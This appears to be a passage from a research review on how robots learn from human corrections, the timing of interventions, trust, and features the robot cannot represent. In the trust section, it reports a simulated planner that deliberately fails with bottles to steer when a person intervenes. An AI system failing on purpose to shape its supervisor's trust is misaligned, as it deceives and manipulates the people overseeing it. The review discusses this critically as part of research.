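Losey and colleagues' model includes a penalty for the person's effort, so it assumes that people trade effort against getting the motion right. The Yale group tested this by measuring the torque that people applied during their first correction in each trial and how close the gripper was to the correct position and angle at the end. They then calculated the correlation between effort and precision for each group, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

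| Motion | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Illegible | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legible | 0.01 | 0.07 |

All six correlations are positive, which the researchers take as empirical support for the trade-off, but the support is weak. Only the two largest are clearly distinguishable from zero, and even a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in precision.

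The researchers also report that the link was weaker for the poor robot when its motion was legible than when it was predictable (p = 0.0075), and they suggest using predictable motion to encourage more precise corrections. But the appendix lists eleven such comparisons. Under the adjustment for multiple tests that the researchers describe, the smallest of eleven p values would have to be below about 0.0045 to be significant.

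The weak correlations do not refute the trade-off either, because the effort a correction requires depends on the robot's error. A person has to move the robot a long way if it is heading for the wrong hole, however carelessly they place the block, while a small nudge can be very precise if the robot is only slightly off. These differences could hide a real trade-off. A better test would give people the same error many times and check whether those who put in more effort ended up closer to the goal. Until then, there is little reason for a robot to interpret a hard push as a sign that the person is being careful.

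### Turning the moment of intervention into data

Jonathan Spencer and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a robot should learn from the moments when people do not intervene as well as from those when they do. As Wang and colleagues explain, the moment of intervention divides the robot's actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In its simplest form, the idea is that each action $a$ in a situation $s$ has a value $Q(s,a)$, and the person tolerates anything above some threshold $B$:

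$$Q(s,a)\ge B\ \text{ while the person watches},\qquad Q(s,a)<B\ \text{ just before they step in}$$

The robot adjusts its estimates of $Q$ until they satisfy as many of these conditions as possible. It can therefore learn from every moment, including during trials that nobody corrects. But it has to treat the absence of a correction as approval, and people often wait before they step in. In the data that the Yale group later used, about three quarters of corrections came in the last tenth of the robot's path. A robot heading for the wrong hole would therefore often infer that most of its path there was acceptable.

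MILE, short for model-based intervention learning, has a more flexible rule. Yigit Korkmaz and Erdem Bıyık introduced it in 2025. It assumes that a person compares what they would like to happen with what they expect the robot to do, using a mental model of the robot. They become likely to step in when the difference is large enough to justify the trouble. Wang and Fitzgerald write a version of this as

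$$P(\text{step in now})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{V_h-\bar V_r-c}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $V_h$ is the value under the person's preferences, $\bar V_r$ is the value they expect from the robot, $c$ is the threshold, and $\sigma$ measures how erratic the person is. The function $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability by way of the bell curve. If $c$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, the person has a 16% chance of stepping in when there is no difference in value, 50% when the difference is 1, and 98% when it is 3.

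In MILE, it is therefore harder to interpret when a person doesn't step in, since they may dislike what the robot is doing but expect it to recover. Alone, though, the mental model would make people slower to correct a good robot, because they would expect it to do well. The Yale group observed the reverse, so the threshold would also have to differ between robots. Wang and colleagues point out that MILE improves how robots behave, but that its inventors did not test whether it describes how people decide.

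### What prompts people to intervene

Wang and colleagues tested this with data from 120 people, who made 3,585 corrections in 7,435 trials. They cite the experiment described above as the source, but it had only 60 participants and 1,950 corrections. The arm, the task and the 64 trials per person are the same in both, so the larger set most likely contains the original 60 people and 60 more. Neither this paper nor the later one by Wang and Fitzgerald explains where the additional people came from. The three papers should therefore not count as three independent pieces of evidence.

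The researchers trained a neural network to predict, at each moment of a trial, the probability that the person had already stepped in. Its inputs were seven features of the robot's motion up to that moment, including how directly the robot was heading for the goal, how closely it followed a smooth path there, how legible and efficient its motion was, and how far it still had to go. For comparison, they trained the same network on efficiency alone, the feature noisy-rational models usually use to explain corrections.

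The network with all seven features better predicted when people would step in, especially late in the path, and how many trials they would correct. No single feature was essential. Removing efficiency worsened predictions of later corrections, so the usual explanation is partly right. Removing the distance to the goal improved most predictions. Wang and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to whether the robot is moving as they expect than to how far it has left to go.

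### Working out the goal from the timing

If a robot can predict when people would step in for each possible goal, it can reverse the prediction. Suppose a person grabs the arm just as it turns towards the blue hole. That would be a strange moment to intervene if blue were correct, and a natural one if red were. With every goal equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(g\mid t_c,\xi)\propto P(t_c\mid g,\xi)$$

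where $t_c$ is the moment of the correction and $\xi$ is the robot's planned trajectory.

The robot also has evidence from the person's hand. From where they grasp the gripper and how they first move it, a second network predicts where they will let go. The robot then compares this point with the places where people usually let go for each goal. Wang and colleagues combine the two sources with a weight $\alpha$:

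$$P(g\mid\text{when, where})\propto P(\text{when}\mid g)^{\alpha}\,P(\text{where}\mid g)^{1-\alpha}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.8, the value that worked best in a preliminary test, so timing counts for more than position. Suppose the timing has a likelihood of 0.3 if the goal is red and 0.1 if it is blue, while the hand's first movement has likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.4. The probability of red would be 75% based on the timing alone, 33% based on the hand alone, and 68% based on both.

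To score these guesses, the researchers needed to know which positions would get a block into its hole. After checking their simulator against a real robot, they simulated 100,000 drops for each shape. Combining timing and position gave better guesses than either alone when the person stepped in during the first 90% of the path. When the researchers included corrections from the last 10%, the combination did worse than position alone.

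Timing also added no information once the correction was over. People usually let go of the gripper very close to the hole, so the robot could infer the goal from the gripper's final position. Timing did not show more precisely which placements were acceptable, although Wang and colleagues had hoped it would. They suggest that it could still help in tasks where the goal is harder to infer from where a correction ends.

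A robot that recognises the goal as soon as someone touches the robot could therefore start helping then, so the person would not have to move it the whole way. This would help with only about a quarter of the corrections in these data, because people made the rest when the robot had almost arrived. The researchers also tested the method only on recordings, so no participant felt the robot help.

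### Separate values for when and how

Wang and Fitzgerald use the timing of corrections to learn what people value and which goal they have in mind. The 876 corrections they used all came before the last tenth of the path, which left enough motion to study before and after each one.

They tried two accounts of what happens before someone steps in. In the first, the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse in the person's eyes, so each moment has a lower value than the one before:

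$$V(x_t)>V(x_{t+1})\quad\text{for every moment } t \text{ before the correction}$$

In the second, the value rises to a peak while the robot seems to be making progress and then falls. Nobody can observe the peak, so the method alternates between estimating where it was and refitting the values to match that estimate.

The next table compares these accounts with learning from the correction itself. The last column gives the average error in predicting how many seconds remained before the person stepped in, and lower numbers are better in both columns:

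| What the robot learned from | Error in identifying the goal | Error in predicting the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Whole corrected path against the plan | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Matched points on the two paths | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Value falling until the correction | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Value peaking and then falling | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

How people corrected the robot best predicted the goal, while the timing of their interventions best predicted the next one. Wang and Fitzgerald therefore keep two value functions, one learned from matched points and the other from the steady decline. Together, the two performed about as well on each test as the better one alone.

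These results come from neural networks. When the researchers used a weighted sum of the same features instead, the error in identifying the goal was at least 1.5 for every method. This is a concern for the many methods that assume a weighted sum, although better features might reduce the gap.

The two value functions also did significantly better than an adapted version of MILE on both tests. This is weak evidence about MILE itself, because the adaptation learns only values, while the original learns how a robot should act. The adaptation also applies $V_h$ to the robot's current state, so it predicts an intervention when the person values that state highly.

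When the researchers tested the values on people whose corrections they had not used in training, the method was not significantly worse at identifying the goal or predicting the next correction. This is encouraging for a robot that has to work with strangers. But the researchers gave everyone the same objective, so the test can't show that the method would cope with people who want different things.

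The forecasting task was also easier than the one a working robot would face. The researchers gave the model the correct goal and tested it only on trials in which the person eventually stepped in. A robot in use would have to work out the goal and predict whether anyone would intervene at all.

The features don't include how often the robot has failed so far. In the original experiment, people waited 0.8 to 1.2 seconds longer to correct the poor robot when its motion was predictable or legible, a difference about as large as the model's average error. A robot that doesn't account for its past failures could mistake a person's low expectations for satisfaction with the first part of its path.

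Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the learned values to control a robot. They leave it to future work to test whether doing so would reduce the need for corrections.

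## Is stepping in a measure of trust?

How well a robot has done so far partly determines when a person corrects it. Researchers usually describe this influence as trust, meaning the person's willingness to rely on the robot when they would lose something if it failed. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) gives the usual view that the less someone trusts a robot, the sooner they will step in. If that were always true, a robot could estimate a person's trust from when they step in, allow for its effect, and treat whatever trust didn't explain as evidence of preference.

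### Ratings, actions and bodily signals

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that a machine will help a person reach their goals in a situation of "uncertainty and vulnerability". Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they look for signs of it in what people report, what they do and how their bodies react.

Most studies measure trust with questionnaires. In a short one by psychologist Bonnie Muir, people report how far they can count on the robot to do its job. Questionnaires ask about trust directly, but they interrupt the work, so researchers often give them only once, at the end. Behaviour is easier to record continuously. Researchers may note whether people accept a robot's help, when they take over from it, or how far away they stay. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) measures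 this distance in virtual reality. Researchers can also record bodily signals such as heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements. These don't require the person to do anything extra, but a racing heart may come from effort or excitement as easily as from distrust.

Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) found in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* that even two trust questionnaires may measure different things. In *Trust Interplay*, Manor, Parush and Erel (2025) asked 30 students to solve puzzles beside a small robot shaped like a desk lamp. When the robot had answered every puzzle correctly, seven of ten students would trust its solution to a difficult task, compared with one of ten when it had mostly been wrong. But only one of the 30 would trust it to support them when they needed it, and the robot's competence made no clear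 difference to that. Trust in a robot arm's competence is probably the kind that matters to somebody deciding whether to grab it.

### What raises trust ratings

Hancock and colleagues combined the results of earlier experiments on trust in robots. Ten papers reported correlations between trust and some other factor, with an average of 0.26. Eleven reported experiments that compared groups, and the average difference in trust was 0.71 standard deviations, which is fairly large. The robot itself mattered most:

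| Factor | Average correlation with trust | Average difference in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Robot overall | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Robot's performance | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Robot's attributes, such as appearance | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Person | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Environment | 0.11 | 0.47 |

Hancock and colleagues conclude that a robot's performance and attributes are the main influences on trust. The evidence for attributes comes entirely from the experiments, since the correlation between attributes and trust is close to zero. The experimental figure for performance comes from only two studies, although their results agree closely.

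Later analyses gave the person a larger role. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) extended the work to all kinds of automation, with 30 studies of group differences. *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, a study of rehabilitation robots, credits the 2016 analysis with showing that the user's characteristics also matter. *Evolving Trust in Robots*, a 2021 update of the original analysis, confirmed that the person, the robot and the context all affect trust. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, suggest that improving a robot's performance builds trust most effectively where people are unsure how reliable it will be, but only one of the two statistical models they used to test this gave a significant result.

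None of this shows that trust makes people step in later. Hancock and colleagues studied what changes trust and note that the experiments measured it almost entirely by asking people once, after the interaction.

### Do trusting people rely on machines more?

*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) collected studies that measured both trust ratings and reliance, meaning how often people used an automated system or followed its advice. The average correlation was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in reliance. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from an experiment with six people.

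People who trusted a system more tended to look at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. This average is uncertain because it comes from three correlations in two experiments, one of which is the same six-person experiment.

These correlations compare different people, and most of the systems were not robots. Someone who generally gives high trust ratings might rely on a machine no more than someone who gives lower ones, yet still rely on it less after seeing it fail. But Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, found that greater reliability raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised reliance.

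The gap exists partly because people also rely on machines for reasons other than trust. Patton points out that someone with too much to do may have to use an automated system whether they trust it or not.

### A robot that plans around trust

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a robot that estimates a person's trust in it and factors that estimate into its choice of actions. The robot clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or take the object themselves.

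Like Bajcsy and colleagues, they describe the problem as a POMDP, but here the hidden part of the state is the person's trust, and the robot knows the rewards. Trust is a number $T$ from 1 to 7. After each object, it changes according to what happened:

$$T_{\text{new}}=a_e\,T+c_e+\text{noise}$$

The numbers $a_e$ and $c_e$ depend on the event $e$, such as the robot succeeding with the can. Chen and colleagues estimated them from 222 people who watched videos of the task online, chose whether to intervene, and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, and it fell more when it had been higher to begin with. When people intervened, trust stayed about the same or fell slightly.

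Next, the model turns trust into a belief $p$ that the robot will succeed with a particular object. The person weighs up what could happen:

$$P(\text{leave alone})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},\qquad x=p\,r_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,r_{\text{failure}}$$

This is the noisy-rational model with two options, where taking over is worth 0. The table gives the rewards from the experiment and works out how often people would leave the robot alone if they thought it had a 60% or 90% chance of succeeding:

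| Object | Reward if robot succeeds | Reward if robot fails | Left alone at 60% belief | Left alone at 90% belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 65% | 71% |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 40% | 80% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 14% | 86% |

Trust has little effect on whether people step in when the robot reaches for a bottle, because dropping one carries no penalty, but it has a large effect when the robot reaches for the glass. The robot therefore does best by starting with the bottles to build trust and leaving the glass until last. A robot that ignores changes in trust starts with the glass because it offers the largest reward.

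Chen and colleagues compared these two robots with 201 people online and 20 in the laboratory. Both robots always succeeded, so every intervention was unnecessary. The trust-aware robot received significantly more reward in both experiments. Online, people intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass than with the other robot. In the laboratory, nobody intervened on the can, and interventions on the glass fell by 71%.

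The results show that the order of the tasks matters, but give less support to the trust model behind it. Average trust ratings did not differ clearly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues suggest that people with the other robot gained more trust from its early successes with the glass and the can. They did not test a robot that always left the glass until last without estimating trust. Such a robot might have done equally well. In the original data, the trust-based model also fitted people's choices only slightly better than one in which trust never mattered, with log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40. The trust-based model has two adjustable numbers per object instead of one, and a standard penalty for the three extra numbers would cancel nearly all of the improvement.

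### Why maximum trust is not the goal

In another simulation, the robot would drop the glass nine times out of ten, so it was better for the person to take over. Chen and colleagues also let the robot fail on purpose and reduced the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3.

The robot that planned for the highest reward began with the can to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person took over, it inferred that trust was already low and had no need to reduce it. If the person did not intervene, it deliberately failed with the bottles to make them more likely to step in when it reached for the glass.

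A robot that planned for the highest trust started with the glass instead. Trust is lowest at the beginning, so the person was most likely to take over then and would not see the robot drop the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs each, the average reward was −1.36 for the first robot and −1.65 for this one. Maximising trust therefore did not produce the best teamwork, although the difference was modest and no real person worked with either robot.

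Deliberate failure also conflicts with the model of Chen and colleagues, which assumes that people don't expect the robot to deceive them and that trust therefore depends only on how capable it seems. Someone who realised that the robot had dropped a bottle on purpose might stop trusting it for a different reason, and the values the model had learned would no longer apply.

### When the robot affects its own evidence

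A robot that plans around trust changes the behaviour from which it estimates trust. Suppose the person is equally likely to think that the robot has a 60% or a 90% chance of success. If they don't step in when the robot reaches for the wine glass, the probability that they believe the 90% figure rises to 86%. If they don't step in for any of three bottles, it rises only to about 57%, assuming their trust doesn't change along the way. By starting with the bottles, the robot avoids interventions but learns little from their absence. When it reaches for the glass, its estimate of trust depends mostly on how much other people's trust rose in the original data.

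The planner can allow for its own influence as long as its model is right. A separate program that learned preferences from the same interventions would have more trouble. It might interpret a lack of interventions as approval when the robot had only chosen tasks that nobody would bother to interrupt. If the robot failed on purpose and this led someone to move the glass themselves, the program might infer that they have a lasting preference for moving glasses themselves.

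Different combinations of trust and preference can also produce the same behaviour. In the formula above, a person who thinks the robot has a 60% chance of succeeding with the glass leaves the robot alone 14% of the time. So does a person who thinks it has a 90% chance but puts the penalty for breaking the glass at 45 instead of 9, perhaps because it belonged to their grandmother. Chen and colleagues' robot can tell these two people apart only because the researchers supplied the rewards. A robot that has to learn how much people care about the glass needs other evidence, such as whether they step in when it carries a cheap tumbler.

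### Why correct a better robot sooner?

Chen and colleagues' planner assumes that trust makes people less likely to intervene. Yet in the Yale experiment, people corrected the more successful robot sooner when its motion was predictable or legible. If a planner like this treated an early correction as a sign of low trust, the more successful robot might return to easy tasks even though its supervisor thought well of it.

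Low trust doesn't explain this result well unless people somehow trusted the better robot less. The Yale group's explanation was that people expected more of the better robot. People can also step in early when a failure would be serious, as the wine glass shows, but that doesn't obviously explain the difference here, because participants had the same bonus at stake with either robot.

The two experiments may also have measured different decisions. Chen and colleagues recorded whether people let the robot attempt an object, and their robot never made a visible mistake. The Yale group recorded how long people tolerated a motion already under way. Someone might gladly let a reliable robot start and still stop it as soon as something seemed wrong.

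To separate the explanations, researchers could first have people watch a robot succeed or fail repeatedly without correcting it, so that those with the poor robot did not grow tired of intervening. Everyone would then supervise exactly the same new motions. Some would be sound, and others would drift off course by the same amount. Half the time the robot would carry a cheap block, and half the time something that cost the participant money if it broke. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

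| Main influence | Which record leads to earlier corrections? | Effect of a costlier object |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | Poor record | Earlier, most of all after a poor record |
| High expectations | Good record, when the motion drifts | Little change |
| Cost of failure | Neither | Earlier after either record |

If people step in because they don't trust the robot, the consequences of a failure should matter most to those who have seen it perform poorly, because they think a failure is more likely. Before the new motions begin, the researchers should also ask participants how likely the robot is to succeed and how large an error they would accept. All three influences may well act together, and the experiment would show the size of each.

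### Estimating trust from movement

Some researchers try to estimate trust before anyone intervenes. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) had 14 people hold a beaker while a robot arm poured material into it. The researchers said the material was hazardous chemicals, but it was coarse salt. From round to round, the robot changed how quickly it moved, how far it stayed from the person and the height it poured from. Motion sensors recorded how soon people started moving, how closely their hand speed matched the robot's, and where their head was pointing.

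After each round, participants chose which motion better promoted trust, the new one or their previous favourite. A combination of machine-learning models predicted these choices from the recordings with 84% accuracy. Reaction time and attention to the task contributed most to the predictions, but one participant paid more attention to the task during motions they preferred, while another paid less.

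The method predicts how people compare motions, and Campagna and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons don't directly measure trust in the robot. A person could prefer a faster pour while trusting the robot equally at both speeds. The reported accuracy is also probably higher than the method would achieve in real use. The researchers had only 210 comparisons, so they generated another 630 artificial ones and labelled each by its nearest real examples. According to their description, they then divided the enlarged data into training and test sets, so many of the test cases were artificial. They also didn't keep each person's data in a single set, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work with somebody new. This matters because the same behaviour can mean opposite things in different people.

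A robot's manner can also change how much people trust it without clearly changing how well they do the task. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had 29 people work with a talking robot to solve a mystery. One version of the robot offered encouragement and help when people seemed to be struggling, and the other mostly answered questions. Among the 24 people who could hold a workable conversation with the robot, trust averaged 67 out of 100 for the helpful version and 39 for the other. Their accuracy was 66% and 60%, which was not a reliable difference.

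With so few people, the experiment could have missed a real improvement in accuracy. The more responsive robot also gave more useful guidance, so participants may have had good reason to rate it higher. When the researchers included the five people whose conversations had broken down, the advantage in trust shrank to about 7 points and was no longer certain. Accuracy also differs from reliance, so the results don't show whether people who trusted the robot more would have let it do more.

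### Following a robot that has already failed

People relied on an unreliable robot during a mock fire in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). The robot first guided 26 participants to a meeting room, and did this badly for half of them. A few minutes later, artificial smoke filled the hallway and an alarm went off. The robot pointed people towards an exit, and all 26 followed its directions.

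Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes some of the earlier failures. The robot, which a hidden researcher controlled, had gone into the wrong room and travelled in circles. During the alarm, it directed people to the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in through. The researchers had expected people to ignore a robot that had just got lost.

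The researchers also tested other kinds of failure with more participants. According to R&D World, 37 of 42 people followed the robot, two waited beside it, and three left through the marked exit. Some even followed its directions towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

The researchers call this overtrust, meaning that people rely on a robot more than its abilities justify. They suggest that the robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure. But people may also have followed it because the researchers had asked them to earlier, or because they suspected the fire was not real. So following a robot, like leaving one alone, is not a pure measure of trust. The sample is also small. If about 13 people saw the robot fail and all of them then followed it, as many as a fifth of people in general might still refuse.

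Georgia Tech Research Institute reports that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The setting may therefore matter as much as the robot's record. A robot that had estimated trust from people's behaviour in those simulations would have badly misjudged what they would do when the alarm went off.

Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) write in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* that repeating the experiment with real smoke is difficult and costly. They built a virtual version so that they could vary more of the circumstances. They also use it to record how people move and look for information, as well as whether they follow the robot. However, people may behave differently than they would in a smoke-filled building because a virtual fire cannot hurt them.

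## What happens when the person cares about something the robot cannot represent?

A robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee over an open laptop. The person at the table pushes the arm away from themselves until it is clear of the laptop, and their hand drifts up a little. The robot represents only two features, the cup's height and its distance from the person. The push increases the height by 0.1 and the distance by 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.5, the update rule for corrections adds 0.05 to the weight on height and 0.2 to the weight on distance.

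The robot has now inferred that this person likes coffee kept away from them and carried slightly higher, though they care about neither. Updating only the feature that changed most would avoid the error about height but not the one about distance. For the rest of the task, the robot will appear to have learned the right preference because its new path misses the laptop. If somebody later moves the laptop to the far side of the table, the robot will take a longer path that carries coffee over it.

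### Missing features and ambiguous corrections

The same push could also mislead a robot that does have a laptop feature. The push moved the cup away from both the laptop and the person, so the robot can't tell which of the two mattered. But the robot is already considering the right answer, and a correction in a different scene, with the laptop on the far side, would identify it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses this kind of ambiguity. The robot uses statistical patterns in a person's teaching to detect which features the teaching left ambiguous, and draws the person's attention to those features when it asks for comparisons. The method assumes that the robot already has a list of candidate features, so it can't help if the laptop isn't on the list.

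If the robot has no feature for the laptop, more corrections won't teach it the right objective, because no combination of height and distance amounts to "avoid the laptop". This is a form of misspecification, a mismatch between the robot's model and the person. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) argue in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either. The robot still only compares its objectives with each other and doesn't check whether any of them is right. Suppose it has just two objectives, and the person's push has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the first and 1 in 10,000 under the second. Starting from equal odds, Bayes' rule would make the robot 91% sure of the first, although neither explains the push.

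### Estimating whether any objective fits

Bobu and colleagues address this problem using the parameter $\beta$ from the noisy-rational model. Designers usually fix $\beta$ in advance, as a guess at how reliably people pick the better option. Here the robot estimates $\beta$ together with the weights and uses it to measure how well its features explain what the person did. The researchers call this measure situational confidence.

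Suppose the robot compares a demonstration with a single alternative. The table shows how probable the demonstration is under a candidate objective that scores it 2 points better or 2 points worse than the alternative:

| $\beta$ | Demonstration scores 2 points better | Demonstration scores 2 points worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

A high $\beta$ fits best when some objective makes the demonstration look good, but if every objective makes it look bad, the lowest $\beta$ fits best because it makes bad choices almost as likely as good ones. At such a low $\beta$, all objectives predict nearly the same behaviour, so the demonstration hardly changes the robot's belief about the weights. Estimates of $\beta$ are comparable only if the robot keeps the overall size of the weights fixed, since doubling the weights and halving $\beta$ would leave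 every probability the same.

To test this, the researchers had 12 people guide a JACO arm as it carried coffee from a high shelf to a table with a laptop on it. The robot considered 19 sets of weights on three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The researchers told participants what to aim for:

| Participants' aim | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
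|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights, with high confidence for 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low confidence in every objective |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | From some demonstrations, high confidence that they wanted to avoid the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, the right one from all 12 |

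The method missed the problem in some demonstrations from the different starting position, because the path that protected the person's clothes also avoided the laptop. Other participants took the shortest way round their body, and the robot correctly had little confidence in any explanation of those paths. When it combined all 12 demonstrations, its confidence in the laptop explanation was lower than it would have been if participants had actually cared about the laptop.

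The table feature caused something closer to a false alarm. It added up the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path, so the best possible demonstration would lower the cup to the tabletop at once and slide it along. Most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot's formula did measure closeness to the table, but it didn't match people's idea of "close to the table".

### Confidence from a single push

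Comparing all those weights and values of $\beta$ is too slow while somebody is holding the arm. For corrections, the robot instead estimates $\beta$ from how much effort the person seems to have wasted:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u_h\|^2-\|u_h^*\|^2\right)}$$

Here $u_h$ is the person's push, $u_h^*$ is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of torques that make up a push, and $\lambda$ is the weight on effort. People would rather not push harder than they need to, so a push larger than $u_h^*$ suggests that they were trying to change something the robot doesn't measure.

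Suppose a robot measures only height, and the push is simplified to a force in newtons. If a person pushes down with 9 newtons and sideways with 3, the sideways force changes nothing the robot measures, and the bracket in the formula is $3^2$, or 9. If they push sideways with 12 newtons, the bracket is 144 and $\hat\beta$ is one-sixteenth as large.

The robot converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability $c$ that its features explain the push, and scales the usual update by it:

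$$\hat\theta^{t+1}=\hat\theta^t+\alpha\,c\,\big(\Phi(\xi_h^t)-\Phi(\xi_r^t)\big)$$

This is the ordinary rule when $c$ is 1, and the robot learns nothing when $c$ is 0. To find out which values of $\hat\beta$ indicate a missing feature, Bobu and colleagues told 12 more people what to correct and recorded one correction from each. $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). Corrections meant for a missing feature still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that always learned from corrections would have learned something false.

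Another 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at a bad angle. In half the tasks, the robot lacked the feature they were trying to correct. In those tasks, estimating confidence significantly reduced regret (p = 0.001), and the robot's weights changed less. When the robot had the feature, the researchers found no significant difference, so the extra caution did no clear harm. Participants reported less unintended learning by the cautious robot, but they didn't rate it as better at understanding or completing the task. That is unsurprising, since a robot without a feature for the cup's angle can't learn to hold it upright.

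The cautious robot might still learn the false lesson from the start of this section. The person pushed the arm directly away from themselves, which is an efficient way to increase their distance from it, so $\hat\beta$ would be high. If they had been sitting at the end of the table and pushed the arm sideways, the robot would probably have detected that it lacked a feature. Bobu and colleagues expect this weakness to grow as robots get more features, because some combination of features will fit almost any single input. Low confidence can also mean that the robot has the right features but the wrong model of how people choose.

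Even when the robot notices that it cannot represent what the person cares about, it still has to respond to the push. It could stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the correction and carry on. If it ignores the correction, it behaves much like the arm under plain impedance control. This is better than learning the wrong thing, but the laptop's owner will have to hold the arm away every time.

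### Teaching the missing feature by hand

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for help when its confidence is low. The person puts the arm somewhere the missing feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, and guides it away until they are comfortable with the distance. The researchers call this movement a feature trace. The person gives several traces, ideally in different directions and from different heights.

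The robot assumes that the feature's value falls steadily along each trace. It trains a neural network $\phi$ that takes the state of the arm and nearby objects and returns a number from 0 to 1. The network should give a higher value to the earlier of any two states on a trace. To allow for unsteady hands, the robot uses the same formula as for comparisons between two motions, with $\phi$ in place of the reward.

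A trace with 39 states, about the average in the experiments, contains 741 such pairs, so a few traces provide a lot of training data. The robot also assumes that all traces start at about the same high value and end at about the same low one. It then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and uses the push that it couldn't explain to update its weights. If that push lowered closeness to the laptop by 0.8, a learning rate of 0.5 gives the feature a weight of −0.4, and the robot starts to avoid laptops.

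A full demonstration can't easily provide the same information. Somebody showing the robot how to carry coffee will never go near the laptop, so the robot doesn't see what a bad position looks like. It also has to learn both what matters and how much from the same movement. Bobu and colleagues compared learning with traces to learning from demonstrations on a real arm, using expert data, in three tasks that each had one missing feature. Rewards learned with traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data tested, even though the demonstrations contained more states. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to learning before deployment, where people teach each feature separately before teaching the combined reward.

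Non-experts could also give useful traces. The study used a simulated arm because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and 12 people with technical backgrounds dragged it with a cursor to teach three features, with ten traces for each. The learned features were far better than untrained ones and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.0964), although a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

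The method assumes that someone who grabs the robot's arm in annoyance can work out which feature is missing and teach it. The study doesn't show this, because the researchers told participants which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract for people to know how to teach.

The designer still had to choose which inputs were relevant. The network's inputs were the positions of the joints and objects and the orientation of the robot's hand. When trained on both positions and orientations, the network learned accidental correlations between them, so the researchers reported results from training on only one or the other. A robot that cannot determine why it needs a new feature has no basis for choosing between the two.

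### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Feature traces can be ambiguous as well. If a cup stands beside the laptop, every trace that leads away from the laptop may also lead away from the cup. Ngui and colleagues propose that people should sometimes correct the scene instead. The robot replays the same motion while the person moves objects around until the motion is acceptable. Since the arm's path, speed and posture stay the same, none of them can explain why the motion became acceptable.

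The robot describes each object by its type, its position relative to the gripper, and attributes such as whether it is open, fragile or hot. A network scores each description and combines the scores into one feature. Moving a laptop 20 centimetres to the left has the same effect on its relative position as moving the gripper 20 centimetres to the right, so the robot can learn from both kinds of correction.

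Ngui and colleagues tested this with a laptop that the robot should avoid, next to a cup that it could ignore. When the traces moved the robot, all four models they tried learned to avoid the area where both objects had been, not just the laptop. When the traces moved the laptop, the model just described learned roughly the right feature. Two models that had to infer the relations between objects learned to avoid too large an area, and the original feature-expansive method didn't connect the feature with the laptop at all.

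In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when the cup it was carrying was open. The original method learned the same rule for open and closed cups, since its inputs didn't include whether a cup had a lid. The two models that learned relations on their own had almost no error for the closed cup, but they could learn that lids matter only because the researchers had listed "open" among the attributes.

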